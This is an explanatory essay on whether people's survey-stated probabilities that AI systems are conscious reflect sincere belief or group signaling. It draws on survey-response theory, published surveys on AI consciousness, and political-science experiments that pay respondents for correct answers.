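# Do stated probabilities of AI consciousness reflect sincere belief or identity signaling?

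## From a private belief to a number on a survey

A stated probability of AI consciousness is the figure a person gives when a survey researcher asks how likely it is that an AI system has experiences of its own. Philosophers, AI researchers and members of the public have all answered such questions. People cite the answers when arguing over how companies and governments should treat AI systems, and mostly take them as reports of belief. Political scientists are more careful with survey answers because, on factual questions that touch a party's record, some respondents favor their own party more than their private perceptions do. Views on AI consciousness may now also signal which camp a person belongs to.

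In *Unconscious by default*, the cognitive scientist Steve Fleming (2026) suspects that his colleagues' remarks about AI consciousness are shorthand for a moral stance, such as gloom about the future or scorn for the technology industry. Some say that of course AI is not conscious, others that it probably already is, and Fleming can find no other clear meaning in either remark. His evidence is the public talk of scientists and philosophers, many of them his friends. People who give a number on a survey may behave differently.

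### Experience without a test

"Consciousness" here means subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, a phrase that goes back to a 1974 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Presumably this is true of a bat but not of a brick. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults, defining subjective experience as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of ..." and giving perceiving and feeling pleasure or pain as examples.

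In everyday use, "consciousness" covers more than subjective experience. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish subjective experience from access consciousness, which a system has when it can use information to reason, report and guide action, and from self-consciousness, which is a system's awareness of itself. They think current AI systems may already have some access consciousness, which leaves open whether they have subjective experience. Sentience is narrower than subjective experience and means experience that feels good or bad. The philosopher Tom McClelland, in an article from the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a self-driving car. In his view, a car that experienced the road would be a huge deal but of no ethical concern, while a car that had feelings about its destination would raise ethical concerns.

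No one can currently test an AI system for subjective experience. We judge what other people feel by their behavior and speech, and someone who winces and complains of pain is probably in pain. But developers train language models to reproduce human talk, so a model will complain of pain whether or not it feels any, and Chandaria and colleagues conclude that such signs are weaker evidence in AI than in people. Examining a system's internal workings helps only if investigators know what to look for, and theories of consciousness differ on that. Some require a certain pattern of information processing, while others require a living body. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that the same system could therefore count as conscious on one theory and unconscious on another. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) argues that both camps overestimate their evidence, because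 what scientists have learned from living organisms does not carry over to artificial ones. He allows that the problem may one day be solved.

Chandaria and colleagues show how much the answer depends on prior commitments. Their model combines a person's confidence in different kinds of theory with a reading of the evidence about a given system. For current language models, it gives anything from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the user's inputs. They warn against reading this as an estimated range for the true probability. Some people are nevertheless confident. Nagel, in interview excerpts from Leiter Reports' *Thomas Nagel on the “ridiculous” idea that AI can be “conscious”* (2026), calls it "just ridiculous" to take the question seriously. The researchers Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi concluded in *Nature* this year that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious,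 however intelligent it becomes. Fleming objects that they count every function a system performs as intelligence, so no experiment on what a machine does could ever be evidence for consciousness. They disagree over arguments, and no current measurement can settle the dispute.

People can still have a degree of belief about a claim they cannot test. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. For example, someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that today's AI systems are conscious has a credence of 0.1, or 10%. A stated credence is the probability the person reports when asked. It may differ from the credence they actually hold, which other people cannot observe directly.

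### Looking a belief up, or making one

On the intuitive "retrieval account", a respondent already has a credence before being asked and reports it. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025), a draft paper on polling, compares this to a researcher entering a code into a vending machine and getting the matching item. The comparison is fair for a question such as the respondent's age.

The political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that people construct most of their political opinions when asked, from a mix of "considerations", each a reason for favoring one side of an issue. This construction account has three axioms. First, most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. Second, they answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. Third, which ones are salient is partly chance, but considerations they have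 thought about recently are more likely to be. Zaller developed the idea in a book the same year.

The theory grew out of evidence that people's survey answers shift over time and with the order of questions. In 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions twice, six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. One teacher told an interviewer in May 1987 that the country needed more public spending because its schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

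Philip Converse had proposed in 1964 that answers are unstable because many people have no real opinion on such issues and pick almost at random to oblige the interviewer. Christopher Achen replied that people have stable attitudes which vague questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman's best evidence against both explanations comes from interviews in which respondents thought aloud before answering. Roughly three quarters showed some conflict on each of three issues, and the balance of their remarks correlated with the answers they chose. Zaller and Feldman concede that this correlation alone does not prove that the remarks caused the answers.

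The two accounts are also compatible. *How We Do Things with Surveys* attributes the vending machine account to the psychologist Roger Tourangeau and his co-authors, which is a little unfair. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, say that a person with a well-formed view may simply retrieve it, but that in most cases no stored belief fits the question and the respondent has to work out an answer. Krosnick (2002), in *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys*, says survey researchers usually allow for both. None of this research concerned AI or probabilities. Still, few people have ever had reason to settle on a percentage for machine consciousness, so most probably construct an answer when asked, though Nagel can presumably retrieve his.

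### Four steps from 10% to something else

Suppose a school librarian named Joan has a considered credence of 10% that today's AI systems are conscious. She would reach that figure if she had an afternoon to think through everything she knows on the subject. On the survey, she has about twenty seconds to enter a whole number from 0 to 100. Tourangeau and Rasinski divide the process of answering a survey question into four steps, a scheme that Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000) later expanded into a book, *The psychology of survey response*.

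She first has to understand the question. If she takes "conscious" to mean "keeps track of what it is doing", she may well think 60%. "AI systems" is also ambiguous. She may picture the chatbot on her phone or any machine in any laboratory, and the chance that at least one system somewhere is conscious cannot be lower than the chance that her chatbot is. She also uses earlier questions to guess what the researcher means. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the obscure Monetary Control Bill. After a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% favored it, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions, apparently because the inflation questions led people to think the bill was meant to reduce inflation. Clearer wording removed the effect for another unfamiliar issue, which is a good reason to print a definition of subjective experience above the answer box.

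Next Joan recalls what she can. Suppose she has five considerations in memory, and each, taken alone, would suggest a probability to her:

| What Joan might recall | Probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| A computer chip is not alive | 1% |
| Developers train chatbots to imitate human talk | 2% |
| A chatbot is a company's product | 2% |
| Experts disagree and nobody has a test | 20% |
| A chatbot once seemed hurt by something she typed | 25% |

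The five average 10%. If only three come to mind, the average can fall anywhere from about 2% to about 16%, depending on which three. Across many people like Joan these differences cancel out, since the average over all possible sets of three is again 10%. But if an earlier question about conversations with chatbots brings the last item to everyone's mind, the expected answer rises to 12.5%, and averaging over many people does not remove that shift. In an earlier paper, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) judged that a single dominant consideration fitted their evidence better than averaging did, though not conclusively. If so, Joan could answer 1% or 25%, depending on which consideration dominates.

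Then she forms a judgment by weighting what she has recalled. If she recalls all five items but counts the chatbot's apparent hurt twice because it was vivid, 10% again becomes 12.5%. Her judgment also depends on what she compares the chatbot to. It may seem more likely to have experiences just after a question about calculators than just after one about dogs.

Last, she chooses a number. She may round 16% to 15% or 20%. She may also raise her figure to be consistent with having agreed on the previous page that companies should look after the welfare of AI systems, or lower it to avoid looking gullible. Tourangeau and Rasinski say the final answer may be a compromise between the respondent's judgment and pressures like these. Thirty years later, in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) found the four-part model still useful but thought it neglected motives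 and social setting, which is a serious gap for studying group loyalty. Loyalty could lead a respondent to knowingly report a number she does not believe at the last step (misreporting), or it could bias what she recalls and how she weighs it at the two earlier steps without her noticing (congenial inference).

### What counts as a sincere answer

A sincere answer reports what the person thinks is true or most likely when they answer. Joan is sincere if she writes 2% on Monday and 16% on Thursday, provided each was her honest judgment that day, and rounding to the nearest five does not make her insincere. She is insincere if she arrives at 16% but writes 5% to avoid looking foolish. If she misreads the question and writes 60%, her answer is sincere, but it answers a different question from the one intended. The definition refers to the moment of answering because, if the construction account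 is right, there may be no earlier number to compare with the reported one. A drawback is that it also counts as sincere someone whose loyalties have biased her reasoning or whose group identity has shaped her beliefs.

Researchers can seldom tell from the answer alone which case applies. *How We Do Things with Surveys* gives the hypothetical example of a citizen who crashes the car while rushing to the polls, never votes, and then tells a pollster that they voted. The pollster records the same "yes" whether the citizen thought the question was about intentions and answered sincerely, or understood it correctly and chose to convey what kind of citizen they are.

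An answer's accuracy differs from its sincerity because it depends on how well the answer fits the world, not the respondent's own view. Joan can sincerely report a low probability for something that turns out to be true, and someone who misreports their view can give a more accurate figure by luck. Researchers can look up the unemployment rate and pay people for getting it right, but for machine consciousness they have no established answer to check responses against.

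Confidence differs from both. A neuroscientist who has weighed the theories for years and Joan may each say 10%, but one long conversation with a chatbot could raise Joan's answer to 30% without changing the neuroscientist's. Likewise, people may answer 50% because they have worked out a view or because they have no idea. Dreksler and colleagues therefore asked separately how sure people were of their forecasts, and the typical respondent in both groups was about "somewhat confident".

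People already rely on such figures. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, told investors before its stock-market listing in November 2026 that the possibility of AI sentience was a business risk. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Philosopher Thomas Nagel Rebukes AI Consciousness Claims* (2026), MIT Technology Review argued that this thinking was not fringe and cited a poll in which 33% of the US public said AI will definitely or probably become conscious eventually. That argument works only if most of those respondents believed the answer they gave.

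Suppose a hundred people report an average probability of 20%. They might all believe 20%. Eighty might believe 5% and twenty might believe 80%, which a researcher would see from the spread of answers. Or all hundred might believe 10%, but half of them report 30% to show that they care how companies treat machines. This last group would give the same answers as a group in which half sincerely believe 10% and half sincerely believe 30%. Some researchers argue that a realistic possibility of experience is enough to justify precautions, and anyone who uses surveys to judge whether people see such a possibility needs to know which group gave the answers.

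Comparisons between groups are ambiguous in the same way. *Measurement*, a chapter on aging and self-report published by the US National Academies, warns that a gap between the answers of old and young people may reflect a true difference, a difference in how the two groups arrive at their answers, or an unknown mixture of both. If AI researchers averaged 10% and animal-welfare campaigners 30%, the 20-point gap could come from what they believe, how they interpret the word "conscious", or what they want others to hear them say.

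## What surveys report about belief in AI consciousness

Published figures for belief in AI consciousness range from 1% to 67%. In a May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the typical US adult saw a 5% chance that any AI system had subjective experience, and the typical AI researcher saw a 1% chance. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, reported that 67% of 300 US adults attributed at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. The Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that about 17% of Americans think some current AIs are sentient.

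In *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), the median forecast among 67 experts was a 4.5% chance that a conscious computer system would exist by 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that 36.3% of people worldwide have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Much of this spread comes from what researchers asked and how they counted the answers.

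| Survey | Date | Respondents | Question and scale | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 825 US adults, 582 AI researchers | Probability that an AI system with subjective experience exists, 0–100% | Median 5% (public), 1% (researchers) |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Published 2024 | 300 US adults | Whether ChatGPT is conscious, rated 1–100 | 67% above the lowest point |
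| Caviola and Saad | February–March 2025 | 67 invited experts | Probability that a "digital mind" exists by a given year | Median 4.5% by 2025 |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 2025 | About 1,050 people in 68 countries | Ever felt that an AI understood your emotions or seemed conscious | 36.3% yes |
| Sentience Institute | November 2026 | 1,344 US adults | Whether sentient AIs exist now: yes, no or not sure | 17% yes |

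### Asking for a probability

Of these, Dreksler and colleagues came closest to asking the public for a credence. Some respondents saw a year and gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by then, while others saw a probability and gave a year. The percentages people usually quote come from the first group, which included 265 researchers and 368 members of the public after the team dropped anyone whose probabilities fell as the years advanced. The survey also asked both groups for the chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience.

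| | Researchers: median | Mean | Middle half | Public: median | Mean | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists in 2024 | 1% | 12% | 0–10% | 5% | 16% | 0–25% |
| Exists by 2034 | 25% | 34% | 5–60% | 30% | 36% | 6.5–60% |
| Exists by 2100 | 70% | 61% | 30–95% | 60% | 58% | 24–95% |
| Never exists | 10% | 29% | 1–50% | 25% | 37% | 3–70% |

The median, or middle, answer for 2024 was 1%, which describes the typical AI researcher well but hides how widely the answers varied. At least a quarter of the researchers answered 0%, while another quarter answered 10% or more. Some of those must have answered far above 10%, because the mean was twelve times the median. Very high answers raise the mean but not the median, and no one can answer below 0% to offset them. For 2100, most answers were high, and a minority who doubted that AI consciousness will ever happen pulled the mean below the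 median.

Respondents also said how confident they would need to be that a system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median was 65% among researchers and 67% among the public. At least three quarters of the public sample put the chance that such AI existed in 2024 at 25% or less, well below the confidence that the typical respondent would require.

The second version of the question produced similar answers. Both groups typically named 2030 as the year by which the probability reaches 10%, and 2050 for 50%. These respondents could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early, but the results of the two versions did not differ significantly. The two groups' timelines did not differ significantly either, though the public gave clearly more weight to "never" where it was an option.

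Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. The emails mentioned AI but not the survey's specific topic, and they offered the equivalent of $50, so researchers with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to reply. The age of the answers is a bigger problem than the low response rate. The paper's November 2026 revision still uses answers from May 2024, when a researcher who said 1% was probably thinking of systems like GPT-4.

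Caviola and Saad more recently surveyed a much more select group of specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, forecasters and philosophers, recruited through research groups and professional contacts. They warn that the sample probably has too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median probabilities were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100, very close to those of ordinary AI researchers. But their question covered only systems whose capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly life can go for them, was at least roughly that of a typical human. That condition should have lowered the figures, and the choice of participants probably raised them, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

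Two earlier surveys covered related questions. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, and Jolien Francken and colleagues published a survey of consciousness researchers in 2022. Dreksler and colleagues describe both as broadly in line with their own result, that AI is unlikely to be conscious now but could be in future. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they don't show what these specialists think of the systems people use now.

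*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) instead derives a probability from expert judgments without requiring any expert to name an overall figure. Six experts judged 2024 language models on every item in a long list of possible signs of consciousness, and ten more judged some of the items. A statistical model then combined the average judgments into a probability under each of several views of what consciousness is, starting from about one in six. Anyone who wanted to push the result in a favored direction would have had to skew many separate judgments, which takes more effort than giving a single number. However, the resulting probability is not a credence that any expert stated.

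### Yes, no or not sure

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is the best source on change over time. The institute asked the same questions of new, nationally representative samples of between 1,099 and 1,344 US adults in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. In 2021, 18% said that some AIs were already sentient. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports a figure of one in five for 2023, and the figure was 17% in both 2024 and 2026. Given a margin of error of about three points, these results show no clear change over the period in which chatbots became part of ordinary life.

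*AI and Consciousness*, from May 2026, describes the public's "increasing readiness" to see consciousness in AI and cites Colombatto and Fleming among others. But Colombatto and Fleming surveyed people only once, so their results cannot show a trend. AIMS did find that more people saw emotions and feelings in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the share had fallen back to its 2021 level. Yes-or-no questions can also miss changes in belief, since a person whose credence rose from 2% to 20% could honestly answer "no" both times.

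Attitudes changed much more than beliefs. Between 2021 and 2026, agreement that sentient AIs would deserve respect fell from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards fell from 59% to 51%. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, adds that the share who expect sentient machines to harm people rose from 69% to more than 82%. If Americans answered the question about current AI mainly to express their feelings about the technology, the share saying "yes" should have dropped as those feelings became more negative, but it barely changed. This is only weak evidence against signaling, because a growing number of enthusiasts could have offset the hostile answers.

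The 17% figure also leaves out the many people who were not sure. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 17% said sentient AIs exist, 45% said they do not, and 38% were not sure. It would be accurate to report either that only about one in six Americans believes in sentient AI or that fewer than half deny it. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, by contrast, people who were not sure had to pick a number.

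Pauketat and colleagues also show how much survey results depend on where researchers find their respondents. While surveying the national sample, they put the AIMS questions to 1,510 US adults on Prolific, a website many academics use to recruit study participants. They chose its "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity.

| Late 2024 | National sample | Prolific sample |
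|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs exist: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AIs exist: no | 45% | 64% |
| Sentient AIs exist: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AIs are possible: yes | 35% | 41% |
| Has had a conversation with an AI or robot | 29% | 64% |

Prolific respondents were more likely than the national sample to rule out sentient AI today, and also more likely to accept that it is possible. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of all the questions. The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and less religious, and had far more experience with AI, but Pauketat and colleagues could not explain the gap by adjusting for such differences. On an index of how much mind people see in AI, the national sample averaged about 46 and the Prolific sample about 41. Based on the background differences the researchers had measured, the Prolific sample should have scored about two points higher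 than the national one, so something they had not measured lowered the Prolific scores.

Dreksler and colleagues also recruited their public sample on Prolific, so their 5% figure may be too low for Americans in general, though nobody knows by how much.

Estimates of when AI will be sentient show a similar spread. In the AIMS survey, people guess how many years from now AIs will be sentient, and Anthis and colleagues report a median of five years in 2023. Dreksler and colleagues' public sample did not expect the chance to reach 50% until 2050. But the same sample expected it to reach 10% by 2030, which is close to the AIMS median, so perhaps people asked only for a guess tend to give the date when sentient AI starts to look possible. Differences between the samples could also explain part of the gap.

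### How a small doubt becomes a majority

Colombatto and Fleming's 67% includes everyone who chose a number above 1 on a scale of 1 to 100, even those who chose 2. The other third chose 1, the flat denial. Their survey asked only about ChatGPT, while Dreksler and colleagues asked about any AI system, so it should have produced a lower figure than Dreksler and colleagues' 5%, but the way of counting made it higher.

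People have drawn opposite conclusions from the study. In a University of Waterloo press release, Colombatto said that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* drew the same conclusion. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for awareness, cites the study as a sign that the idea "finds little traction with the public". The 67% figure is compatible with both readings, since most people could have chosen 5 or 90. A rating of 30 is also ambiguous, because one person may mean a 30% chance of full consciousness and another may mean certainty that ChatGPT is slightly conscious.

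The study also found that people who used ChatGPT more often rated it as more conscious. Using it may lead people to see it as conscious, or people who already see it that way may use it more. Experience with AI cannot fully explain belief, since Prolific respondents had more experience with AI and were less likely to believe in sentient AI. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes crediting a model with experience from crediting it with intelligence, so people can be impressed by a chatbot's reasoning without thinking that it feels.

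Another common claim, that one in three chatbot users has thought a chatbot might be conscious, probably comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's figure of 36.3%. It also appears in the project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The question behind the figure seems to come from the fourth round, on relationships between people and AI, which had 1,052 participants according to *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*.

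The Collective Intelligence Project asked participants whether they had ever felt that an AI truly understood their emotions *or* seemed conscious. Someone who felt understood by a chatbot should answer yes, even if she is certain that it feels nothing. Even the second half of the question concerns only how the AI seemed, and an AI can seem conscious to someone who believes it isn't. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that when participants were asked what had given them this impression, 45 agreed with "The AI was able to give the feedback I expected", which describes a useful tool. Yet the project's summary, *How the World Lives with AI*, presents the result as "One in three people believe that their AI might be conscious".

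This third is easy to confuse with two other survey results. The poll that MIT Technology Review cited found that a third of Americans expect AI to become conscious eventually. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, a third of respondents gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating.

The Collective Intelligence Project also reports large regional differences. Between 93% and 100% of participants in Arabic-speaking regions agreed with a statement that AI is a well-oiled machine without consciousness, compared with 19% to 22% in southern Europe. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because a round of about 1,050 people in 68 countries averages only about 15 participants per country. Still, a gap of more than 70 points is hard to explain by chance alone.

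### The same beliefs, counted four ways

The US figures of 5%, 17% and 67% could all come from one set of beliefs. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 33 see a 0% chance that some AI system today is conscious, 25 see a 5% chance, 25 see a 15% chance and 17 see a 65% chance. The median is 5%, the mean is 16%, and 67% of the group give conscious AI some chance. If people say "yes" whenever they think something more likely than not, 17% will say that conscious AI exists. The real surveys used different wording and asked different people, so this example shows only that the published figures do not have to contradict each other.

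Insincere answers would affect the four numbers differently. The first row below shows the numbers if everyone reports their true credence, and each other row shows them with one group's answers changed.

| What people report | Median | Mean | Share above 50% | Share above 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports their credence | 5% | 16% | 17% | 67% |
| Ten people who believe 15% say 80%, to show concern for AI welfare | 5% | 23% | 27% | 67% |
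| Twenty people who believe 0% say 1%, to seem open-minded | 5% | 16% | 17% | 87% |
| All 25 people who believe 15% say 0%, to avoid looking gullible | 0% | 12% | 17% | 42% |

A few people who exaggerate wildly can raise the mean by several points without changing the median. The share of respondents above zero isn't affected by exaggeration among people who already gave some chance, but it jumps when many people move from 0% to 1%. The median can also mislead, because it drops to zero if enough people in the middle play down a modest credence. Dreksler and colleagues' median of 1% for AI researchers could reflect an honest consensus, or many of the researchers could privately think 10% and prefer not to say so.

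## Paying for correct answers and two explanations of what it does

Political scientists face the same puzzle with party supporters, but on questions whose correct answers are known. US unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) cite a 1988 national survey in which over 80% of strong Republicans said that unemployment had improved, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats. Larry Bartels concluded in 2002 that such gaps show that supporters of the two parties perceive the economy differently. But perhaps many Democrats knew or suspected that unemployment had fallen and preferred not to credit a Republican.

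Researchers can test this by offering some respondents, picked at random, money for correct answers and comparing their answers with those of respondents who get no offer. The offer gives nobody new information about unemployment, so if it shrinks the gap between the parties, at least part of that gap was not a settled difference in belief.

### What a convenient answer costs

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) models a respondent who cares about being honest, earning money and making her party look good. Suppose a Democrat is asked whether unemployment rose or fell under a Republican president. Her congenial answer, the one that makes her party look good, is "it rose". She assigns probability p to that answer being correct and 1 − p to "it fell".

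She gets more satisfaction from an answer the likelier she thinks it is to be true, so honesty is worth p to her if she says "it rose" and 1 − p if she says "it fell". If the researcher offers a payment I for a correct answer, she expects to earn I × p from the first answer and I × (1 − p) from the second. The congenial answer also gives her c, her taste for cheering, which is zero for someone who doesn't care how her party looks. The model measures I and c on the same scale as honesty, so I = 1 means that the money matters to her as much as honesty does. Her totals are:

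- "It rose": (1 + I)p + c
- "It fell": (1 + I)(1 − p)

She gives the congenial answer if the first total is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

If p = 0.3, she thinks unemployment probably fell. Without payment, the right-hand side is 0.4, so if her taste for cheering is 0.6, she says unemployment rose, against her belief. A payment of I = 1 doubles the right-hand side to 0.8, and she switches to the answer she thinks is true.

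| Probability she gives to the congenial answer | Cheering needed, unpaid | Cheering needed, I = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.5 both answers are equally likely to win the money, so she loses nothing by cheering, and no amount of payment for correctness can change her answer. Above 0.5 she gives the congenial answer sincerely. Payment therefore discourages cheering least when people are most unsure, because that is when they give up the least expected money by cheering.

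Suppose, for example, that Democrats and Republicans share the same beliefs, and that their tastes for cheering are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone thinks there is a 70% chance that unemployment fell, all the Republicans will say it fell, and so will the 40% of Democrats whose taste for cheering is below 0.4. The other 60% of Democrats will say it rose, which produces a 60-point gap. A payment of I = 1 reduces the gap to 20 points. If everyone instead thinks the chance is 50%, all the Democrats will say it rose and all the Republicans will say it fell, so the gap is 100 points with or without payment.

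A gap may remain when people are paid for correct answers because the parties really disagree, because some people enjoy cheering more than they want the money, or because they have no idea which answer is right. To address the last possibility, Bullock and colleagues also pay for "don't know". In one of their numerical examples, a "don't know" is worth 1.25 to the respondent, counting both the money and the satisfaction of admitting ignorance. At p = 0.5 and I = 1, the uncongenial answer is worth 1 and the congenial one 1 + c. Someone with a mild taste for cheering, say c = 0.1, would then choose "don't know", although no payment for correct answers alone could have changed her answer.

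### Cheering with a slider

In Bullock and colleagues' model, a respondent chooses between two answers, whereas many surveys on AI consciousness ask for a probability. The following extension, which is not in their paper, only illustrates how the same trade-off might work on a slider. A respondent with credence p enters a number r between 0 and 1. She would like people to take the welfare of AI systems seriously, so she gains c × r from reporting a higher number. She loses h(r − p)² by departing from her credence, where h is the weight she puts on honesty. Because the distance is squared, the loss is tiny for a small exaggeration but grows quickly as the exaggeration gets larger.

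Now suppose a researcher could pay her for accuracy, deducting I times the squared distance between her number and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the system is conscious and 0 if it isn't. Moving away from her credence would then cost her a further I(r − p)² on average. She chooses r to maximize

cr − (h + I)(r − p)².

Raising r a little gains her c and costs her 2(h + I)(r − p) per unit. She stops where the two are equal, at

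r = p + c / (2(h + I)).

A respondent with a credence of 0.10, a taste for cheering of 0.4 and an honesty weight of 0.5 reports 0.50 if she is unpaid and 0.20 if she is paid for correct answers with I = 1.5.

A person who wants to express doubt about machine consciousness would subtract as much from her credence as the enthusiast adds, but she cannot report less than zero. If her credence is also 0.10, she reports 0 with or without payment. Payment would narrow the gap between the two people from 50 points to 20, but only because the enthusiast's answer changed. A researcher might wrongly conclude that only enthusiasts exaggerate their views.

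The exaggeration does not depend on p here, so a credence of exactly one half is no longer a special case. Being unsure probably matters instead because a person who has never settled on a number may feel that one figure is hardly more dishonest than another, which means a low h. If h is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the unpaid enthusiast with a credence of 0.10 reports 0.90.

No one has a verified answer to whether an AI is conscious, so researchers cannot pay people for correct answers or tell whether someone who says 50% believes it or believes 10% and is exaggerating. Some scoring methods try to reward honest credences without a verified answer, but the experiments on political facts all relied on having one.

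### A lottery ticket and a few cents

In October 2008, just before a presidential election, Bullock and colleagues put twelve factual questions to an online sample of Americans. Their analysis covers 419 people who called themselves Democrats or Republicans. Each had 20 seconds per question. Bullock and colleagues told about half of them, selected at random, that every correct answer would enter them in a drawing for a $200 gift certificate. They estimated that this made a correct answer worth about 17 cents.

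To compare questions, they converted every answer to a scale from 0 (the most Republican answer) to 1 (the most Democratic). In the unpaid group, the largest gap between the parties was 0.24, on whether US deaths in Iraq had recently gone down. There was no gap on whether the budget deficit had grown under President George W. Bush, as 88% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans correctly said that it had. Across the eight questions with a clear gap, the gap averaged 0.118 without the lottery and 0.053 with it, a reduction of 55%.

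That estimate is rough, with a margin of error that runs from about a fifth of the gap to nine-tenths of it. The researchers also picked the eight questions based on the gaps in the unpaid group. Some of those gaps were probably large by chance, which would make the effect of payment look bigger than it was.

Their second experiment avoided that problem by selecting questions based on answers people gave before anyone mentioned payment. In spring 2012, they recruited Democrats and Republicans mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Respondents answered by moving a slider. One group received a flat 50 cents. Another received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. A third group received the same payment for correct answers, plus between a fifth and a third of that amount for each "don't know".

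| Group | Partisans | Average partisan gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 89 | 0.145 | |
| Paid for correct answers | 327 | 0.058 | 60% |
| Paid for correct answers and "don't know" | 379 | 0.028 | about 80% |

On a question about the change in unemployment under Bush, gaps of this size would put Democrats' and Republicans' average answers 0.9 percentage points apart with a flat fee, 0.4 points apart with payment for correct answers, and 0.2 points apart with both payments. Paying 10 cents per correct answer cut the average gap by more than half, and paying $1 cut it by 80%. The reduction didn't grow steadily between those amounts, and 75 cents reduced the gap less than 10 cents did.

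These figures come from the 2013 working paper and are practically unchanged in the 2015 journal article of the same title. In their review *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, Bullock and Lenz (2019) give the published reductions as 56% in the first experiment and, in the second, 60% with the payment for correct answers and 80% with the two payments combined.

"Don't know" answers can account for the extra reduction in the third group's gap, which brought the total reduction to 80%. Respondents who could earn money for "don't know" chose it for 48% of their answers. Bullock and colleagues counted every "don't know" as the same neutral value for both parties, so each one reduces the gap automatically. If 48% of the second group's answers had been replaced at random with that neutral value, its gap would have fallen from 0.058 to 0.030, almost exactly the third group's figure. The extra reduction is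 therefore not evidence that the remaining answers became less partisan. However, people did give up about half of their answers, including ones that favored their party, for a few cents.

Many of them apparently knew they were guessing. A blind guess with the slider would be right about one time in six, and anyone who could rule out a fifth of the scale would earn more, on average, by guessing than by taking a fifth of the prize for "don't know". Yet people offered a fifth still chose "don't know" for 46% of answers. Some may have preferred a small certain sum to a gamble. But when another group could choose "don't know" without earning anything for it, they did so for only 15% of answers, so people seem reluctant to admit ignorance without being paid. Two of the experimenters, Huber and Gerber (2018), wrote in their slides, *What Ordinary Survey Data Can (and Cannot) Tell us About Partisans'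 Views*, "People don't know, and they know it". Surveys that require a percentage for AI consciousness make such people enter a number anyway.

Payment also weakened the link between answers and votes. In the unpaid group of 2008, people whose answers were one standard deviation more Democratic than average were 22 percentage points more likely to favor Barack Obama. In the paid group, the difference was 13 points. Unpaid answers apparently reflected some party loyalty as well as beliefs about the facts, which inflated their correlation with voting. If stated probabilities of AI consciousness also reflect some loyalty, their correlation with support for AI welfare would be inflated in the same way.

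### The same questions with better samples

Prior and colleagues had run similar experiments in 2004 and 2008, with national probability samples of 618 and 1,511 people, which represent the country better than volunteers from an online marketplace do. Each survey had five questions on economic conditions, including the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. Some respondents earned money for each correct answer, $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008.

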